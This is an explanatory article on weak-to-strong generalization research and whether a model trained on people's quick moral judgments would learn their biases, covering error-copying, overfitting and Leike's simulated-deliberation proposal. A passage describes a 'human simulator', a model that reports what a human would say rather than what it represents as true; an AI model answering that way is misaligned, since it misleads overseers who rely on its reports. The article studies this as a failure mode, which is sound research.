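# Would a model trained on ordinary value judgments learn people's biases? What weak-to-strong experiments suggest

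## Weak supervisors, strong students and models that predict values

A capable model trained on the answers of a less capable supervisor model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the term in December 2023 while studying how people might supervise future AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In their experiments, the capable model almost always outperformed its supervisor, though it also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

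A similar problem arises when developers train a model to predict what people value. The people who supply the training answers may respond to moral questions quickly and give answers they would withdraw after more thought. The model might learn to reproduce those answers, including their mistakes, or it might learn the values people were trying to express. The weak-to-strong experiments offer some evidence about which to expect, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

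### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The task is simple to state, as *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory* (2023) points out, but a model that does it well has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts and how people argue, including about right and wrong.

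Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each example has a label, the answer the model is trained to give. A hard label is a single answer, such as "this action is wrong". A soft label spreads probability over the possible answers, say 0.8 for "wrong" and 0.2 for "not wrong", so it partly records how sure the labeler was.

During fine-tuning the model usually minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy. If the label puts probability y on "wrong" and the model puts probability p on it, the penalty for that example is

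−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals y. Nothing in the formula depends on whether y is correct. A model that fits its labels perfectly therefore reproduces the labeler, errors included.

Chatbot developers depend on people's preferences as labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and say which they prefer, as Jan Leike explained to 80,000 Hours around the time he became co-leader of OpenAI's new Superalignment team. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these comparisons, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model therefore already predicts human preferences, and it is trained only to match what the raters preferred.

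### The three-step experiment

RLHF works well as long as people can tell good behavior from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when they can't. One of their examples is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any reviewer could reliably check for safety. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they scaled the situation down and put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. For each task they did the following:

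1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor. They then used it to label examples outside its training data.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when supervision is no obstacle.

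For the language tasks, they split each dataset in half. The supervisor learned from one half and produced soft labels for the other, so the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

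PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means it matched the strong ceiling despite learning from poor labels, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor. Measuring the accuracy of the supervisor, ceiling and student requires an answer key. Burns and colleagues had one for every task, but they acknowledge that nobody will have one for superhuman work that people cannot evaluate.

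It wasn't obvious in advance that PGR would be above zero. The training objective rewards the student for matching the supervisor, and with unlimited data a student that did this exactly would have a PGR of 0. But the student may already have the relevant ability from pretraining. A large model that can write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, even if no one has trained it to report on that. Poor labels might then be enough to show it which question to answer, and it could answer from what it already knows instead of learning the task from the supervisor.

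With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, the student did outperform its supervisor in nearly every case, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 public language datasets, as yes-or-no questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
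| Reward modeling on ChatGPT comparison data | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

The weakest result was in reward modeling, the task closest to values because it involves predicting what people prefer. Burns and colleagues say they cannot explain why reward modeling differed from the language tasks. Four of the 22 language datasets also concern values. They come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. The published charts replace dataset names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how the students did on those four.

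These results are also limited as evidence about values, because the reward modeling task used human judgments as the correct answers. The flawed labels came from a small model trained to imitate those judgments. The worry about value predictors is that the human judgments they learn from are themselves the flawed labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" introduced the idea of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Its strongest student was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Other researchers have extended the set-up in several directions.

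### Leike's proposal for a value predictor

A value predictor is a model trained to predict what people value, or what they would judge right, in a given case. *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) describes an ambitious one. It appeared nine months before the weak-to-strong paper, which Leike co-wrote.

Leike started from the problem that AI systems constantly face questions on which reasonable people with the same information disagree, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke or what it should say to someone who asks about abortion. At the time, technology companies mostly settled these questions themselves, with staff writing content policies and training models to follow them. Leike wanted to involve the public through a process based on deliberative democracy. In a "mini-public", a small group of randomly chosen citizens learns about an issue,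 discusses it and reaches a decision. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there may be millions of questions to settle. Leike therefore proposed recording a limited number of real deliberations and training a language model to simulate the rest.

The data would come from people of varied backgrounds, paid to deliberate over questions that come up in chatbot use, such as culturally sensitive requests and gray areas in a content policy. AI assistants would gather the relevant facts and help them understand the subject. The participants would discuss each question, look for a compromise and explain how they decided. Each would also write a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics or firm moral convictions. Leike preferred this to demographic categories because people in the same category often disagree.

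Fine-tuning would then teach the model to imitate each participant's side of the deliberation, given that participant's background. For a new question, the developer would run many copies of the model, each with a different background, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions by a vote or some other rule. A ChatGPT user who objected to an answer could press a button to start a simulated mini-public on it and read the whole debate. Leike intended this as a much cheaper approximation for the countless small decisions, and did not want it to replace real democratic decisions on important matters.

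Leike found the usual measure of imitation quality, how well the model predicts the recorded words, uninformative because it mostly reflects phrasing. Participants could also rate how well the model represents them. The measure closest to the goal is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, but it is also the most expensive because it requires holding real ones.

Leike's proposal would train a model on recordings of considered judgments, which people actually give after a specified amount of time, information or discussion. An opinion poll mostly collects ordinary judgments, the answers people give at once, without special information or time. Leike saw his approach as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this as roughly what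 existing people would want an AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

The proposal deliberately stops well short of that ideal, since Leike meant it to represent the people of today. If their moral views changed, developers would have to record new deliberations and train again, so the system would make moral progress only as fast as people do. Leike also pointed to an unresolved difficulty with making the simulated citizens smarter. They might decide better, but real people tend to change their values as they get more education and learn to think more critically, and someone has to judge which of those changes are improvements.

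*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog post on how AI companies specify their models' values, states the objection more sharply, warning that the scheme could bind the whole future to the opinions of a dozen average people from a single year. Retraining might not fix this, because an AI that followed those opinions might allow an update only if the same dozen people would agree to it. The post also acknowledges that the scheme gives no single organization unlimited power and seems less likely to go badly wrong than asking an AI to work out the moral law for itself.

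### Would people defer to reflection, and can models simulate it?

Some evidence suggests that people would accept the results of a reflective process even when they dislike them. About 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered a questionnaire on moral disagreement. They disagreed about abortion and national borders, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their mind on a moral belief in the next ten years. The surveyors then asked whether good social policy comes from each of seven sources, including democracy, very long thought and debate between well-intentioned experts. On average respondents agreed, and they agreed more when they imagined these procedures in a future society of highly intelligent, well-informed and well-meaning people. Agreement dropped when the imagined outcome contradicted their own beliefs, and dropped further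 when the issue was abortion. Even then, respondents still agreed on average for every source except the approval of friends and family.

The surveyors inferred that people would probably support aligning AI with the results of some reflective process rather than with current moral beliefs. This inference goes fairly far beyond the data.

None of the questions mentioned AI, and the sample was not nationally representative. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are given, and most people in this sample expected the procedures to lead towards their own opinions.

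A separate question is whether a model can work out what a reflective process would conclude. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six language models with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panelists who took a side, 57.0% favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents, giving each one the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

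Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across the simulated panels. After the simulated citizens debated in groups of six, a majority in all six panels favored halting it. The results were similar when the simulated citizens could not see one another's arguments, with final shares within nine percentage points of those after debate. Every model correctly gave the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, without a persona, so the problem was not that the models didn't know the real outcome.

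Jang and colleagues did not test Leike's proposal. They gave general-purpose models five facts about each person and a discussion much thinner than the real one, whereas Leike would fine-tune a model on recorded deliberations and supply a page or two of biography. But their result suggests that the proposal would depend heavily on the recordings, since these models did not simulate a deliberating public well without them.

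Recordings of careful deliberation cost much more to collect than quick answers, so a developer who wants a value predictor will be tempted to train it on ordinary judgments and hope that its predictions turn out better than those judgments. The people who judge quickly would then be the weak supervisor, like the small model in the OpenAI experiment. The strong student is a model whose pretraining text includes a great deal of moral argument, including second thoughts and changes of mind. The strong ceiling would be the same model trained on people's reflective endorsement, meaning what they would stand by after reflecting well, but nobody has a set of such labels.

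If people's quick answers are the weak supervisor, a model trained on them might learn those answers or the ones people would stand by. Suppose raters, judging fast, call a lie more serious when the liar has a foreign name, and nearly all of them would disown the difference if they were shown it. A model that fits their labels closely will learn to be harsher on foreign names, while one that generalizes as Burns and colleagues hoped would learn the standard of honesty the raters were trying to apply and use it for everyone alike. Both models would agree with the raters on most cases, so a high score on the raters' own answers would do little to tell them apart.

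## When a strong student copies its supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues had an answer key, so they could pick out the test questions their weak supervisor got wrong and count how often the student gave the same wrong answer.

The simplest measure of copying in these experiments is student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. After plain fine-tuning on weak labels, agreement was high for every task and model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a student agreed with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. Where it did, the two must have shared some mistakes.

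### Counting copied errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor answers 700 of them correctly. The student, after training on the supervisor's labels, does the following:

| | Student agrees | Student disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 670 (both right) | 30 (new mistakes) | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong | 210 (repeated mistakes) | 90 (corrected mistakes) | 300 |
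| All questions | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The student is right on 670 + 90 = 760 questions, so its accuracy is 76%, and it agrees with its supervisor on 88% of them all. If the strong ceiling is 90%, PGR is (76 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.30. The student has closed almost a third of the gap but still repeats 70% of its supervisor's mistakes.

More generally, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the student accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. For yes-or-no questions,

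student's accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − c)

agreement = a·r + (1 − a)·c

Agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it makes new ones. In the example, it repeats 210 mistakes and makes 30 new ones.

PGR depends only on accuracy, so it doesn't measure how much a student copies its supervisor. Another student might also reach 76% but make mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's. It would be right on 532 of the 700 questions the supervisor got right and on 228 of the 300 the supervisor got wrong. Its PGR would again be 0.30, but it would agree with the supervisor on about 60% of the questions and share 72 of the supervisor's mistakes instead of 210. If those mistakes came from a prejudice against foreign names, the first student would have learned most of the prejudice, while the second would just be wrong fairly often.

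A student can share its supervisor's mistake without copying it, because some questions mislead almost any model and the student might have answered them wrongly without seeing the supervisor's labels. A fairer count of copied mistakes leaves out questions that the strong ceiling model, a model of the student's size trained on correct labels, also gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports this count for 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of the mistakes that the ceiling model avoided. This share would probably have been higher with plain fine-tuning, because these students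 were trained with the confidence loss, an extra term that reduces copying.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues also followed the student's accuracy on correct labels while it trained. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually rose until the end. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started dropping, well before the student had gone through its training data once. (One full pass through the data is an epoch.)

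The student's test accuracy fell within the first epoch, when every example was still new. Falling test accuracy is the usual sign of overfitting, but this drop can't come from memorizing repeated examples, as overfitting does in most settings. The student was getting better at predicting how its supervisor answers questions in general, including questions neither had seen in training.

To measure how much copying the supervisor's mistakes hurt each student, the researchers found the point in training when it did best on the correct test labels. PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training on the language tasks, and about 5 points higher on reward modeling. The researchers call stopping there cheating because it requires the correct labels. A developer without them could stop when the student best predicts the supervisor's labels on examples held back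 from training, but on the language tasks this still left PGR about 10 points below its best. The supervisor's labels are a poor guide to when to stop because a student that has learned the supervisor's mistakes predicts those labels better.

In reward modeling, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap, so even stopping training at the best point would leave most of it open. Overfitting therefore explains at most a small part of the poor result. On chess puzzles, some large students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning.

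*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports significant overfitting to wrong labels in three other series of language models, on two mathematics benchmarks. On a much larger scale, Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models to match a smaller model's predictions of the next token, using between 8 and 512 billion tokens of text. The larger student had lower error than its teacher only when the amount of text was limited. With enough text, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Their explanation is that the larger model can represent any function the smaller one computes, and will settle on that function once it has seen enough of the smaller model's outputs. They add that this explains why the student ends up matching its teacher, but not why it did better with less text.

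If value labels work the same way, collecting more quick judgments could eventually make a value predictor worse by making it copy those judgments more closely.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get and the training objective rewarded agreement. The drop in agreement was strongest on the items where the supervisor was wrong. It also showed up in cross-entropy, so it wasn't just an effect of counting right and wrong answers. Overall agreement fell with student size on chess and reward modeling as well.

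Weak-to-strong experiments suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there isn't much fine-tuning data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, found similar difficulties.

On chess, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor but also recovered a smaller share of the gap, so less agreement doesn't always mean more success. A chess position has many legal moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one. A larger student also has a higher ceiling, so the same gain is a smaller share of the gap.

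Goel and colleagues measured how similar the student's mistakes were to the supervisor's before any weak-to-strong training. The more similar the mistakes, the less the student gained from training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models). The trained student also reverted to its earlier answers more often on new questions than on its training questions. This may partly explain why large students copy less, since their earlier answers are better.

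The errors discussed so far are ones that small language models make because they are small, and they may be irregular and hard for another model to reproduce. A simple habit might spread much more easily. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one by asking models to score eight items and return the scores as a list. Some models, the teachers, were first fine-tuned on data in which 20% of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The students, from the same model families, made this mistake at most once in 808 answers before training.

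After plain fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, the students made the planted error about as often as their teachers did. Across six student-teacher pairs, the students' error rate rose by 19 to 23 percentage points, and the teachers' own rates were between 19% and 22%. The same happened in two further tests with a different planted error, a repeated item in the middle of the list. These teachers were larger than their students, so the experiment didn't test weak supervision, but it shows that a student can fully acquire a simple, regular mistake that it hardly ever made before.

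Li and colleagues then compared two ways for a teacher to correct answers that the student writes itself. In one, known as forward KL, the student takes a cross-entropy step toward the teacher's choice at each token. The other, reverse KL, compares how likely the teacher and the student each find the tokens the student actually wrote. If the teacher makes an error with probability q and the student with probability p, the student's log-odds of making it change at these approximate rates:

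forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2η·p(1 − p)·(logit q − logit p)

Here η is the step size and logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). The factor p in the second formula makes the push tiny when the student almost never makes the error. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the initial push (leaving out η) is about 0.4 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL.

The formulas correctly predicted which method would pass the error on, though not how fast. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the rate of the early-stopping error by an average of 13 to 23 points, depending on the pair, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05. But reverse KL sometimes only delayed the copying. When training ran five times longer, three of eight students in one family copied the error. Students in that family that already made the error in about 0.1% of their answers copied it within the original 42 steps. Models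 pretrained on human writing presumably start with some tendency toward common human biases, so reverse KL might give a value predictor little protection against them.

A standard check could also miss the copied mistake. In one model family, the student made it only about a fifth of the time, so the mistake disappeared when the student always gave its single most likely answer. A value predictor with a modest bias in its probabilities could pass a similar check.

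### Random errors and predictable errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that the key factor was how easy the supervisor's errors are to imitate, and ran several small experiments in which they controlled those errors.

One experiment turned each of a set of science questions into a long list of numbers, or features, taken from the internal activations of a mid-sized language model as it read the question. The supervisors and students were simple linear classifiers trained on these features, and the language model itself stayed unchanged. A supervisor could use only the first k features, while its student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

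They tried three kinds of wrong labels:

- When the labels came straight from such a supervisor, the student did not improve on it substantially. Agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
- When they took the correct labels and flipped a random selection, enough to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When they took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of those at random, the student ended up close to the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor. It had recovered from the random flips and kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

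The last result is the most informative, I'd expect, for labels from people, which contain both careless slips and shared leanings.

The linear classifiers are a simplification, so the researchers also fine-tuned whole models on altered labels. In each set of labels, they flipped just enough correct ones to match a real weak supervisor's accuracy, and varied only which ones they flipped: random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items the strong ceiling model was least sure about, or those it was most confidently right about. The students' results differed greatly, even though all the sets were equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak supervisor, they often improved for a while and then learned the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster.

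The length of an answer has nothing to do with whether it is correct, but a model can detect it very easily. Likewise, a model judging a story about a lie can easily detect a foreign name, which has nothing to do with whether the lie was wrong.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label errors with consistent, plausible ones. They fine-tuned a small model (about 395 million parameters) to choose among fixed options, such as which department should handle a support request. With clean labels it was right 86.9% of the time. Randomly replacing 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option that models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost when 40% of the labels were random. Each of the three results with wrong labels comes from a single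 training run. The researchers also used the test items to find the most confusing options, which may exaggerate the harm. Because the non-random errors were both consistent and plausible, it isn't clear which property caused the extra loss.

A model's own errors can have the same effect. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn to add increasingly long numbers by training on their own answers. The models tolerated random corruption of up to 80% of the training data, but when the data was similarly accurate, they did worse with their own errors than with random ones.

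In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's opinion on whether the answer was correct and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels just by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

The student had the same pretraining as before and saw the same questions, so it presumably still had the knowledge to do better, but fine-tuning didn't reward it for using that knowledge. This is an artificial version of what alignment researchers call a human simulator, a model that answers by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what it represents as true. Burns and colleagues use the term imitation saliency for how readily a model can represent, and so copy, its supervisor's way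 of answering. They expect it to be higher when the supervisors are people, whose writing is common in the pretraining data, than when the supervisor is a small model.

### Why fitting removes noise and keeps bias

A linear model shows where the difference between random and patterned errors comes from. Suppose raters score how serious various lies are, and write the score for case i as

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + b(xᵢ) + εᵢ

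where f(xᵢ) is the score the raters would stand by, b(xᵢ) is a patterned error that depends on the case, and εᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The student predicts scores as a weighted sum of d features of each case, and chooses the weights that minimize the squared difference from n observed scores.

Geometrically, this procedure projects the scores onto the set of functions the student can represent. Write P for the projection. Because P is linear, it acts on each part of the label separately, and the fitted model is Pf + Pb + Pε. If the student can represent the right standard, then Pf = f, and its expected squared error on the training cases is

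average of (Pb)² + σ²d/n

The second term shrinks toward zero as the number of scores grows, but the first does not change, so the student keeps whatever part of the patterned error it can represent.

Now suppose half the liars have foreign names, spread evenly over all kinds of lies, and raters add one point of seriousness for a foreign name. Their scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of two points. A student with a feature for foreign names will estimate the penalty as 1 point, give or take about 0.4 with 100 scores or 0.04 with 10,000, so more data makes it learn the bias more reliably. A student with no information about names can't represent the penalty, and would rate everyone's lies half a point too harshly.

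The first student would still look very successful, even though it keeps the whole penalty for foreign names. The raters' mean squared error is 4.5, of which 0.5 comes from the bias and 4 from the noise. With unlimited data, the student's error is 0.5, and a model trained on correct scores would reach 0. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines PGR with errors in place of scores. By that definition, the student recovers (4.5 − 0.5) / 4.5, or about 89%, of the gap.

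Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version for students that learn by this kind of projection. Let e be the supervisor's error, and split it into the part Pe that the student can represent and the remainder Qe that it can't. Let A be the error the student would have even with correct labels. Then

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

where ‖·‖² means the average square. The student beats its supervisor exactly when ‖Qe‖² is larger than A. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the largest error lies outside what the student can represent. The accuracy of the labels alone therefore doesn't settle how good the student will be.

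Without an answer key, comparing a student with its supervisor also can't show whether training made the error larger or smaller. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are all identical, and only the unknown correct answers differ. Training on one of the supervisors increases the error in one situation and reduces it in the other, and no amount of unlabeled data would reveal which situation applies. A developer who noticed a value predictor disagreeing with its raters would face the same problem without some evidence of which judgments the raters would stand by.

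The similarity of the two models also matters in theory. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) distinguishes random label noise from errors a supervisor makes by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. In that analysis, the supervisor passes on less error when the two models represent such features less similarly.

### How training time and the amount of data change the result

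The larger GPT-4-family students copied their supervisors' errors less, although by the projection argument alone a more capable student should copy more, since it can represent more of those errors. The larger students may have copied less partly because fine-tuning stops long before a student has fitted its labels completely.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out the effect of stopping in a simple neural network where only the last layer learns. The teacher's answers break down into components, and the student learns each at its own speed ψ. After training for time t, it has absorbed a share

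1 − e^(−ψt)

of that component. Suppose the right standard has speed 1 and the teacher's error has speed 0.01. At t = 5 the student has absorbed 99% of the standard and about 5% of the error. At t = 500 it has absorbed 99% of the error as well. Accuracy against the truth therefore rises early and falls later, as it did in the OpenAI experiments.

With unlimited training, the student in this model reproduces its teacher. If training stops at the best moment, the student's error can be as low as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.1 (on a scale where the target has size 1) could become 0.01, but no lower. This benefit depends on the error being slow to learn. If the speeds in the example were reversed, the student would learn the error first, and stopping early would leave it with most of the error and little of the standard. The fast copying of errors on long prompts looks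 like a case of this. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear regression, where the student copies the teacher's error in full in the directions it has already learned and greatly reduces it in the rest.

Early stopping isn't essential, however. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student that trains until it fits every label exactly and has no more capacity than its teacher. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it doesn't get enough of the signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. When the student has more features than the teacher, there is one regime where the number of labels must still stay within limits, and another where more labels help as long as the student is wide enough.

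In the earlier calculation, more labels always reduced the effect of noise. This result differs because the noise has a different source. Zeinalpour and Najafi's teacher picked up its noise from its own training data and makes the same errors every time it gets the same input, so the student is trained on patterned errors. Human raters make both random and patterned errors. One rater's slip of attention is unlikely to recur in the next rater's answer, so more labels will average it out, but a leaning that most raters share recurs in every new batch.

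The student's starting point matters as well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student that pretraining has already brought fairly close to the right answer. If r is its remaining distance, then fine-tuning on weak labels pulls it toward the right answer with a strength of at least

μr² − φr

where μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ is a limit on how far the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. The expression is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. Training is therefore sure to help until the student comes within about φ/μ of the right answer, and after that there is no guarantee of further progress. A larger bias means an earlier plateau. Without pretraining, the same model fails to learn the task even from correct labels, because it starts too far away for the pull to overcome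 the noise.

Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of checkpoints from different stages of pretraining in two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their weak supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining. The equivalent for a value predictor would be a model that had already learned from its pretraining text something close to the judgments people would stand by. Training on quick judgments could then help bring out what it had learned, but a bias shared by most raters would still limit how close the model could get to the judgments people would stand by.

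## What counts as a mistake in a value judgment

A quiz answer is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. To count the mistakes in the judgments that train a value predictor, we first have to decide what standard to check them against instead.

### What could take the place of the fact

The easiest standard to measure is agreement with other people, under which a judgment is mistaken if most people reject it. By that standard, anyone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it was mistaken. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, value judgments have correct answers, as quiz questions do, but nobody can look those answers up to label the data, and philosophers disagree about what they are.

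A person's own goals are another possible standard. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, call a way of deciding biased if it systematically keeps people from achieving their goals. They point out that people can know about such a bias and still show it, so it need not involve breaking a rule they accept. But it is hard to say what a person's goals are. If a parent's only goal is that the child survives, refusing a vaccine that is safer than the disease is a mistake. If the parent also wants never to cause a child's death, refusing may not be a mistake.

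Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, which leaves little room for mistakes. As the economist Kirby Nielsen explained to Caltech, if someone picks apples over oranges, economists usually conclude that they prefer apples, and it would sound crazy to tell them that they really like oranges more. But people do sometimes say this about their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore let the person who chose decide whether the choice was a mistake. They define breaking a rule of good choice as a mistake if the person would stop breaking it once they understood what the rule and their own choices imply.

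Reflective endorsement extends this idea from rules of choice to value judgments in general. A label is mistaken, for a given person, if that person would reject it after reflecting well. A majority can be mistaken in this sense, and one person may reject a label after reflection while another endorses it. A value predictor is meant to predict what people value, so moral truths that nobody would accept even after reflection are outside its task, though moral realists may be right that people can reflect well and still be wrong.

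### Four reasons for the same answer

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, studied a common judgment that looks like a mistake. They asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic in which their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine could prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

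Someone who only wanted to give the child the best chance of surviving would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9, and these reluctant participants averaged about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine. A parent with a limit of 5 would turn down a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children did this, about 300 more children would die.

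Suppose four parents consider the vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, and all of them answer "don't vaccinate". They might have quite different reasons:

| Source of the answer | What happened | What would reveal it | Is it a mistake for this parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The parent misread a number, or found the choice nearly a tie | Asking the same question again | Yes, if the parent would normally answer "vaccinate" and stand by it |
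| Framing or order effect | The question mentioned deaths from the vaccine first, and another wording would have produced "vaccinate" | Asking in a different wording or order | Yes, if the parent would stand by the other answer |
| Unreflective bias | The parent always refuses, but would disown the refusal after thinking it through | Giving the parent time, facts and arguments | Yes |
| Settled view | The parent always refuses, and would still refuse after thinking it through | The same, with the opposite result | No, even if most people disagree |

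The linear model in the previous section had a single function f for the scores that raters would stand by, as if they all agreed. With disagreement and wording included, person i's answer to question x becomes

y = vᵢ(x) + bᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x, s) + ε

where vᵢ(x) is the answer the person would stand by, bᵢ(x) is unreflective bias, gᵢ(x, s) is the shift that comes from using version s of the question, and ε is random noise. Let y be the highest vaccine risk a parent would accept. Asking the same parent many times and averaging the answers removes ε. Asking in several versions also removes g, provided the shifts cancel out. That leaves vᵢ + bᵢ, and further quick answers can't separate the two. A parent with v = 10 and b = −5 will give a limit of 5 every time, and so will a parent with v = 5 and no bias.

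If a developer asks every question in only one version, the framing effect doesn't average out either, so a model can learn it as reliably as it learned the penalty for foreign names.

Disagreement causes a further problem when the developer doesn't record who gave which label. Suppose half the raters have a settled limit of 5 and the other half 10. For the vaccine with a risk of 7, half will answer "vaccinate" and half "don't vaccinate". A model that minimizes cross-entropy will give each answer a probability of 0.5, just as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. A model trained to predict the limits themselves by least squares will predict 7.5, a limit none of the raters hold. Leike's proposal to give the model each participant's background would help, because the model could learn that different people hold different views.

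### What paired questions can detect

Researchers usually detect framing effects by describing the same options differently to different groups. The textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments* gives an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When participants were told that a program would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22% of another group preferred the program when told that 400 people would die. Few people would defend this difference, since both descriptions refer to the same outcome.

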